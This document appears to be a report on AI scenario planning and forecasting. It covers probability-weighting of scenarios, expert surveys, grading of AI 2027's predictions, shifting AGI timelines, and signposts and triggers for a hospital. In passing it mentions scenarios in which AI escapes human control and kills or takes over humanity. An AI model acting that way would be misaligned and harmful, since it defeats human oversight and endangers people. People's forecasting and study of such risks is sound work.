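Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, which are impossible for history because it happens only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make, some of them in response to the scenarios. They worried that readers would mistake expert opinion for knowledge and overlook how uncertain the future was.

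Schneider was right that users weight the scenarios themselves, since averaging a plan's results across scenarios gives each one a weight. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that choices matter, but forecasters can state which choices they assume. For instance, they could estimate the chance of Take-Off if the UK government takes no new action, as the British scenarios assume. The worry about false authority is a good reason to publish the whole spread of expert answers instead of one average.

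Planners can also collect everyone's probability estimates before anyone reads the scenario narratives, then withhold the results until the group has tested its plan against every scenario, including those it considers unlikely. This can provide much of the benefit of both approaches.

### Calculating one probability from three scenarios

Suppose the hospital's three advisers agree that the milestone has a 5% chance of being reached by the end of 2030 if AI progress slows, 35% if it continues and 90% if it takes off. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the board doesn't know how likely each speed of progress is, it can conclude only that the chance is between 5% and 90%.

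To get a single figure, an adviser assigns each speed a probability, multiplies it by the chance of the milestone at that speed, and adds the results. With probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for the three speeds, the calculation is 0.25 × 5% + 0.50 × 35% + 0.25 × 90%, or about 41%.

| Adviser | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Chance of the milestone by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
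| First | 25% | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| Second | 50% | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| Third | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The second and third advisers disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but that is enough for one to think the milestone likely and the other to think it unlikely. Moving ten percentage points from "slows" to "takes off" raises the milestone's probability by 8.5 points, so they should spend most of their discussion on the chance of a take-off.

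All three may have overlooked something, such as a war or a ban on AI agents. The first adviser could reserve 10% for "none of these" and scale down the other weights to total 90%. The three known speeds then contribute 0.9 × 41%, or 37%. The total is 37% if the milestone never arrives in the unlisted futures and 47% if it always does. The range is as wide as the reserved weight, so reserving 30% would give a range of 29% to 59%.

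Repeating the calculation for other years produces a timeline. The last column uses the first adviser's original weights.

| By the end of | If progress slows | If it continues | If it takes off | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 2030 | 5% | 35% | 90% | 41% |
| 2032 | 10% | 60% | 97% | 57% |
| 2035 | 20% | 85% | 99% | 72% |

The milestone becomes more likely than not in 2031 or 2032, and it has about a 54% chance of arriving between the start of 2029 and the end of 2035. This gives the board a date range with a stated probability, although that probability depends entirely on the advisers' judgement.

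The definitions can make it hard to see where most of that judgement is made. If a take-off means that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, then in a take-off AI can almost certainly handle hospital referrals by that date. An adviser who gives a take-off a 25% chance has therefore already given the referrals milestone roughly a 25% chance or more of being reached by 2030.

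Forecasters can make a scenario's probability easier to examine by breaking it into steps. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If an adviser saw a 30% chance of AI reaching that level by 2027, and a 40% chance that progress would then speed up that much, the chance of a take-off by this route would be 12%.

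AI may eventually supply many of these estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But the hospital needs answers to conditional questions, such as how likely the milestone is if progress slows. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

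### Scenarios that overlap

The calculation works only if every possible future belongs to exactly one scenario. The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and may move from one to another.

If there are 100 equally likely futures, progress might slow in 40 of them, continue in 40 and take off in 30. These add up to 110 because in ten futures progress slows until 2029 and then takes off. An adviser who used these figures as weights would count those ten futures twice, once with a 5% chance of the milestone and once with a 90% chance. Scaling the weights down to total 100% would hide the double counting without correcting it.

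One remedy is to sort futures by a single measure on a single date, such as the share of cognitive tasks at which AI outperforms experts at the end of 2030. The ten awkward futures would then count only as take-offs. This works well enough for the three speeds of progress in the British set, but not for its five full scenarios. A future with the good security of Slow Burn and the cheap AI of Open Frontier fits neither scenario. Each scenario's weight also has to cover a group of similar futures, and somebody has to decide which futures belong in the group.

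Planners can avoid drawing these boundaries by asking which scenario the world will most resemble, since almost every future has a closest match. But Slow Burn would then also cover futures in which AI stops improving, and the advisers would have to account for those when estimating the chance of the milestone.

### The expert panel's weights

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. In the summer of 2025, it asked the panel which of three scenarios would most closely match what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software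 jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A predicted share of the vote is not a probability, since an election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

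Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, defended the question partly because it lets the institute reward accurate answers. The institute nevertheless changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress, so nobody could choose stagnation. Murphy replied that a slower future would still match the slow scenario best, and that some panel members thought that scenario had already arrived. Such wide disagreement was possible partly because each scenario covers both software and robots. If AI in 2030 outperforms every software engineer but can't unload a dishwasher, it isn't obvious which scenario that future matches.

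*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, asked directly for probabilities. It used the same three scenarios with a separate group of people between October 2025 and February 2026. Its AI experts came from AI companies and policy organisations.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
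| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages are similar, but people within each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If the hospital's estimates of 5%, 35% and 90% also applied to these scenarios, the four groups' averages would imply a 28% to 33% chance of the milestone. An economist who weighted the scenarios 60/33/7 would put that chance at 21%, and one who weighted them 17/63/20 would put it at 41%.

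In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the people in this survey had. The panel may still be underestimating progress. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that the best time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the spring survey had closed.

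Planners who borrow these weights should check that they describe the same events as their own scenarios. The licensing agency's shutdown clause was worth having if the chance of Take-Off was above one in six (about 17%), and the AI experts gave rapid progress a 16% chance. But in Take-Off the AI also escapes human control. If that happened in half of all rapid-progress futures, the chance of Take-Off would be only 8%, too low to justify the clause.

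For some decisions, the probabilities assigned to scenarios hardly matter. The economists' median forecasts of annual growth for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by their average probabilities, these give 2.5%, which is consistent with the group's overall forecast of 2.5%. But Karger and colleagues calculated that differences between scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variance in these forecasts. The rest came from uncertainty and disagreement about growth within each scenario. Knowing which scenario was coming would therefore do little to help a finance ministry predict growth, though it would help the hospital a great deal in predicting its milestone.

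### From a possible harm to a likely one

A scenario can show how a harm might come about without showing how likely it is. A reader of the race ending of *AI 2027* can look for points at which somebody could have stopped the AI before it killed everyone, but cannot learn from the story alone whether the chance of such an outcome is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

To estimate the overall chance of a harm, a forecaster needs the chance of each scenario and the chance of the harm in each one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides some estimates of the chance of harm in different scenarios. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

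The institute's summary gives no figure for moderate progress. If the risk there is between 2% and 10%, weighting these figures by the AI experts' probabilities of about 38%, 46% and 16% gives an overall risk of roughly 3% to 7%. This estimate is rough because it mixes the answers of two groups. In this estimate, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the moderate scenario, which storytellers tend to neglect.

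The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurred, it had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A hospital that prepared only for a more dramatic scenario, such as an engineered virus, might neglect the generators it would need in a power cut caused by faulty software.

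The probabilities assigned to scenarios apply to benefits as well as dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. A government that decides rapid progress is more likely should therefore raise its estimates of both.

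### Preparing without odds, and paying for it

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around one estimate. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. These planners look for plausible situations that would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation.

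The hospital can use forecasts to decide which dates its scenarios should cover. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, so one scenario should cover that period, even if the board doubts AGI will arrive so soon. The expert panel's later dates justify another scenario, in which the hospital needs its clerks until the contract ends. Sarma and colleagues add that plans made for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones.

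This advice works well for cheap preparations, such as writing an emergency plan, but is less useful for setting a budget. A pandemic, a flood, a cyberattack and a supplier's bankruptcy are all plausible and serious, and most hospitals could prepare better for each. No hospital can afford to prepare fully for all four, and the three tests don't rank them. Defence ministries have the same problem when they choose between ships and missiles, and their choices imply some judgement about the odds even if nobody writes it down.

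The price of a safeguard determines how precise the odds must be. Suppose a safeguard will save the hospital £10m if the milestone arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. At £1m, it is worth buying if the chance of the milestone arriving by then is above 10%. The three advisers' estimates are 26%, 41% and 60%, so the board can buy it without settling their dispute. At £4m, the chance has to be above 40%. The second adviser, at 26%, would refuse, and the third, at 60%, would buy. The first adviser reserved 10% for the unexpected, so has a range of 37% to 47% and can't decide. The board must then either examine the case for a take-off more closely or find a cheaper safeguard.

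Sometimes a budget can be split so that only part of it depends on how likely each scenario is. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects this to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A bank that trusts these forecasts could cover a doubling of losses in its regular budget, since losses at least double in both scenarios, and hold a reserve for any further increase.

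## Have scenario sets contained what happened?

A hospital that prepares for an AI milestone at any time from 2028 to 2036 is relying on the milestone to arrive in that period. A scenario set covers an outcome if the outcome falls within the range from the lowest to the highest value in any of its scenarios. Shell's scenarios of January 1973 did not cover the oil price that followed. The highest price in any of them was $6.15 a barrel, and within about a year oil cost around $11.

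Planners can always improve coverage by widening the range. If Shell's team had written one scenario with oil at $1 and another at $100, it would have covered the real price without helping anyone decide whether to build a refinery. When a range has a stated probability, forecasters can penalise width. The score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it, and lower is better. With oil at $11, a range of $2 to $6 scores 4 + 50 = 54, a range of $1 to $100 scores 99, and a range of $2 to $12 scores 10. Most scenario sets have no stated probability, so nobody can score them this way, but anyone comparing them fairly still has to consider width as well as coverage.

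Covering several uncertainties at once is harder. If the range for each of six independent uncertainties has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the chance that all six do is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Even if all six do, the set may not include a scenario with the right combination. For example, it might have one scenario with capable AI and mass layoffs and another with weak AI and few layoffs, but none with capable AI and few layoffs.

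### Two older records

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. These were single forecasts rather than a scenario set, so each could be scored as right or wrong. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged that fewer than half had come true by 2000. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

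Albright linked the success of the computing forecasts to long, steady trends in performance and cost. This is some reason to take trends in AI seriously, since AI depends on the same falling cost of computing. But Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely, so they were far too confident overall.

Emissions scenarios have a better record. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) compared four generations of scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2018. Emissions rose by roughly 60% in that time and stayed fairly close to the middle scenarios of each generation.

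However, the world total hid regional differences. Emissions in developing countries followed the rapid-growth scenarios, while those in rich countries stayed closer to the sustainability scenarios. The scenarios also did less well on renewable and nuclear energy. A company deciding what kind of power stations to build, and where, would have cared more about these details than about the total. Emissions are also easier to project than AI, because power stations and vehicles last for years, which keeps the total from changing very fast.

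### The British scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science prepared its first AI scenarios for a summit in November 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warned that the team had worked quickly and that parts could soon be out of date. An annex to the new edition lists what changed.

| Scenario of 2023 | Closest scenario of 2026 | Changes to its scores |
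|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

These changes are not a count of errors. Open Frontier has a lower capability score, but its AI is not necessarily weaker than the old scenario's, because even a 1 on the new scale means better AI than that of 2026. The team lowered Take-Off's safety score to match the scenario's themes, not in response to events. The scores are also rough. The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.

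The Government Office for Science has also renamed its AI Disappoints scenario, which is better evidence that it had changed its mind. It now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

Nobody can fully score the 2023 set until 2030, but its weakest scenario, AI Disappoints, is no longer possible as written. In that scenario, AI in 2030 has improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s, though more slowly than many expected, and investors are looking for the next big thing. AI rarely loses a capability once it has it, so progress can exceed the lowest scenario years before the deadline. By September 2026, AI could solve 94% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By October, AI had also solved hundreds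 of important open problems in mathematics.

The rest of the set has held up better. In AI on a Knife Edge, systems with "high general capability" are spreading quickly through the economy, and one may be so capable that nobody can evaluate it for every use. This describes December 2026 reasonably well, so events have moved towards the top of the range without clearly leaving it. But "high general capability" could describe very different systems, and such vague wording can widen the range as much as extreme numbers can.

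The 2023 team also deliberately excluded any largely favourable scenario, because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. If AI had gone well with little government action, the set would not have covered it. Augmented Growth partly fills this gap.

The least advanced scenario in the 2026 set, Slow Burn, may also already assume too little progress. In it, AI in 2030 outperforms experts where people can check the answers, but it has trouble producing new insights and cannot make scientific breakthroughs by itself. Yet AI had solved those hundreds of open problems less than four months after the office published the scenario. Mathematics could count as a task that Slow Burn's AI does well, since people can check a proof, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find is also a new insight.

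Progress Stalls, the slowest of the OECD's four trajectories, became outdated even sooner. When the paper appeared, the time horizon METR had measured was already three times the scenario's figure for 2030. AI progress could still stall, but it would do so at a much higher level of capability than the scenario describes. An agency testing its plan against a stall should therefore assume today's AI capabilities instead of the scenario's.

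### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is one story with two endings, so it covers almost no range of outcomes. But it includes many numerical predictions with dates, so real progress can be compared with the story's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of that pace.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
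| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the story had it rising 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the story. The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. The writers averaged over categories and got 58% to 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

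Progress on the same measure can look slower or slightly faster than forecast, depending on the baseline. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose 0.66 times as fast as on the writers' original published graph, but that graph contained an error. The time horizon rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their forecasting model that matched the story's dates.

The writers used the 65% figure to move the story's dates. The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that AI will keep progressing at the same fraction of the story's speed, although the story speeds up sharply in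 2027.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% and used 75% for its calculations. The increase may come partly from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included SWE-bench, one of the slowest measures.

The same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes several misses that can't be expressed as a pace. In the story, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made computing power a priority, but the writers saw no sign of this. They had also expected the public to pay more attention to AI, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The story's OpenBrain had become secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff, but the writers thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that standard. Their forecast of the gap between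 the US and China was closer. The story had China's best models about six months behind, and one index put the real gap at about four months.

### Five months ahead

Three months later, the writers decided that real events had overtaken their story in one important respect. Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data. On an index that combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's best models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

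METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in the speed of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The total increase was 0.9 times the original speed, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72 when added to the original speed of 1. The team calculated that the *AI 2027* scenario reached this level five months later.

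This judgement covers one measure at one company, so it does not contradict the grade of 75%, which was an average over many measures. It also depends heavily on METR's guess, and the estimate changes with assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Under other assumptions METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the same calculation would credit AI with a speed-up of only 8%. METR removed from the public report the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change, so outsiders cannot check that step.

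In August, even the most aggressive version of the writers' own forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR is right, the outcome was above the model's 5th-to-95th percentile range.

One such miss can justify a large change of view. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% probability to a model in which this outcome had a 4% chance, and 10% to a faster model in which it had a 40% chance. (Only the 4% is a real figure; the others are hypothetical.) The forecaster should now consider the two models about equally likely (0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, and 0.1 × 40% = 4%). If METR's estimate is too high, the change should be smaller.

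### How the forecast dates moved

The writers' own forecasts moved later for nine months and then earlier for ten. The table gives the date by which each writer thought a milestone was 50% likely. The last row is different, because there both thought the milestone would probably arrive during 2027. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

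| Milestone | When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
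| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date, partly because of corrections to the forecasting model and partly because AI tools had slowed programmers down in a trial. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the shift back toward earlier dates in April. The time horizon METR measures was doubling faster than they had thought, and a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the standard for an Automated Coder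 from a three-year task to a one-year task.

The rows for different milestones are not comparable. Kokotajlo's "December 2030" is for AGI and his "2027" is for automated research, so the gap between them does not mean that his forecast moved by more than three years in 2026. In August the writers also began to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. Before that, they had not been clear about whether they were allowing for a government slowdown.

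New evidence should sometimes change a forecast date, so a change doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is doing badly. Dates that always moved in the same direction would be worse, because the forecaster could have predicted the next change and made it at once. But these changes were large compared with the time left. A hospital that timed its safeguards to Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI would have given itself nearly five years. By November, the writers gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028, little more than a year away.

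The ranges changed less than the medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range will probably include the real date, but at 43 years it is too wide for a hospital to plan a contract around.

Other forecasters accept the direction of the November change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. The writers' own methods also give different dates. A simple extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, while the main model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match METR's estimate.

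### Other people's forecasts

The changes in the writers' dates matter more because other forecasters were inaccurate. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

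| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
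| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds by October 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |

The mathematics forecast was the worst of these. It was the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

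Todd traces many of the errors to how people extended trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd had also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small but is a doubling, so the same improvement from 10% may lead to 20% rather than 12%.

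Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them would be too low for the same reason if AI improved faster than expected, so they don't amount to many separate tests. Forecasts made a year ahead look better, with errors in both directions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench, where they forecast 88% and the result was 81%.

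The errors can also become clear within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author forecast METR's time horizon for 2026 in mid-January and by early March considered the forecast clearly too conservative.

### Direction, speed and omissions

Most of these errors were about speed. On capability, hardly any forecaster got the direction wrong. AI improved, companies earned more from it, and it took over more of the work of developing AI. Even *AI 2027*, which was aggressive when it appeared, overestimated the pace on some measures and underestimated it on others.

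Forecasts of how people would respond were less reliable. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, placed two events too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in the story. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025. The story also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. *AI 2027* made a similar error by predicting a Chinese national project that did not happen.

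Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a frequent critic of AI forecasts, called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026). Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also rejected the timeline but thought the project had started important discussions about risk. Progress in 2026 has weakened the objection that the story's pace was unrealistic, although its most extreme events, such as superintelligence and an AI takeover, have not happened and may never happen.

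The Independent's January 2026 article also reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its predictions by about three years. The project objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, and had wrongly implied that it was once confident about 2027. The project was right about the comparison, but three years was close to the actual delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by three and a half, if a forecast that gives only a year is treated as the middle of that year.

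Another critic examined the model behind the original dates and found several mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed to correct most of them and paid the critic $500, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The November evidence supports them on that point, though it doesn't show that the original model was sound, because a flawed model can still give a date that is about right.

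Marcus makes a different criticism in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, drawing on the writer Casey Mock. Mock argues that forecasters of this kind expect officials to pursue their interests sensibly, and don't account for bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalry. Marcus's example is a dispute in early 2026 between the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei refused to let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and Hegseth made a deal with OpenAI instead.

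Lifland gives a partial answer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The writers had to choose a specific goal for the AI in their story, but they gave it only about a 10% or 20% chance because any specific choice was unlikely to be right. In politics, likewise, nobody should expect a story to name the official who falls out with a supplier. But Mock's point is broader. If the writers expect everyone to act sensibly, their stories will tend to leave out the whole class of events that happen when people don't, however many versions they write.

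Scenario sets may also miss how AI affects the economy. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid progress were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. As Todd points out, most forecasters did not expect large effects on output or employment by now, so the absence of these effects does not prove them wrong. But if AI keeps improving quickly while most organisations change slowly, every score in the British set of 2026 could stay within its range even though no scenario contained that combination.

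Errors about timing are easier to repair than omitted events. If AI reaches the licensing agency's milestone two years early, the agency's plan may still work if it can bring forward the training, the budget and the safeguards. But if its scenarios never included a dispute between its government and its supplier, the agency has no plan to adjust, and its contract probably has no clause covering the dispute.

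## Keeping the scenarios current

An organisation can bring its preparations forward only if it notices early enough that AI is advancing faster than its scenarios assumed. Planners therefore choose signposts, observable indicators of which scenario the world is moving towards, and decide beforehand how to respond to each one.

### Choosing signposts

The hospital group wants to know whether AI progress is slowing, continuing or taking off. AI companies' revenue is easy to follow, but it would probably grow in all three cases, so it wouldn't help the board tell them apart. Job cuts at other hospitals would differ more between the scenarios, but would come only after agents had taken over the work. Suppliers' test results come early, but suppliers can pick tests on which their products do well.

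Tests by outside researchers are harder to game, but they become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions regularly, keeping some secret, and tracking several imperfect measures instead of looking for a perfect one.

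The hospital could make its own signpost from 200 old referrals whose correct handling it already knows. It would give them every month to the best agent on the market, with no help from staff. An agent must be able to handle individual referrals correctly before it can run the service for a month, so the test should give some warning of that milestone. The hospital would have to keep replacing the test referrals, because a supplier sees every referral its agent handles and could train later agents on them.

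### Turning a signpost into a trigger

A trigger is a signpost value at which a prepared action or review begins. The hospital's trigger might be 190 correct referrals out of 200, with no dangerous mistakes. When an agent reaches it, the director of operations starts a nine-month programme to install monitoring and train a team that can take over from the agents. The director is responsible for acting on the trigger and has a budget that the board has already approved. If nobody had this responsibility, the result could be ignored. The board would also spend the first months arguing about what to do if no action had been prepared.

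Test results also depend on luck. If an agent that isn't good enough still passes one test in ten, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of monthly tests is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If the trigger requires two passes in a row, the chance falls to about 10%, but the hospital learns of a real change at least a month later.

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on their cost. If the programme costs £1m and saves £10m when the hospital needs it, the hospital breaks even with nine false alarms for every real one. It can make false alarms less expensive by using two thresholds. At 170 correct referrals it would write the training material and get quotes, and at 190 it would start spending large sums.

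### How much warning a threshold gives

Suppose the hospital wants to finish this programme before agents reach a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The Government Office for Science's figures end at 12 hours in February 2026, and going from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings. Those figures imply a doubling roughly every three months, though the office also gives a doubling time of seven months.

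| | Three-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 12 hours to 40 hours | About 5 months | About 12 months |
| Result of a nine-month response begun at 12 hours | About 4 months late | About 3 months early |
| Horizon at which to begin a nine-month response | 5 hours | 16 hours |

The last row is the 40-hour target divided by 2 raised to the power of the response time over the doubling time. With three-month doublings, a nine-month response spans three doublings, and 40 ÷ 2³ is 5 hours. A hospital that waited for the 12-hour reading would therefore have been too late on the fast trend. It could also shorten its response by doing six months of the work in advance, and then wait until the horizon reached 20 hours.

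Both doubling times have some support, because the estimate depends on which years are included. METR (2026) estimated 196 days using models released since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2024 best reflects the recent pace but uses the fewest models.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5 hours, AI was still nine months from the 40-hour threshold even on the fast trend, but if it was 66, AI had already passed it.

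### Whether METR's test still works

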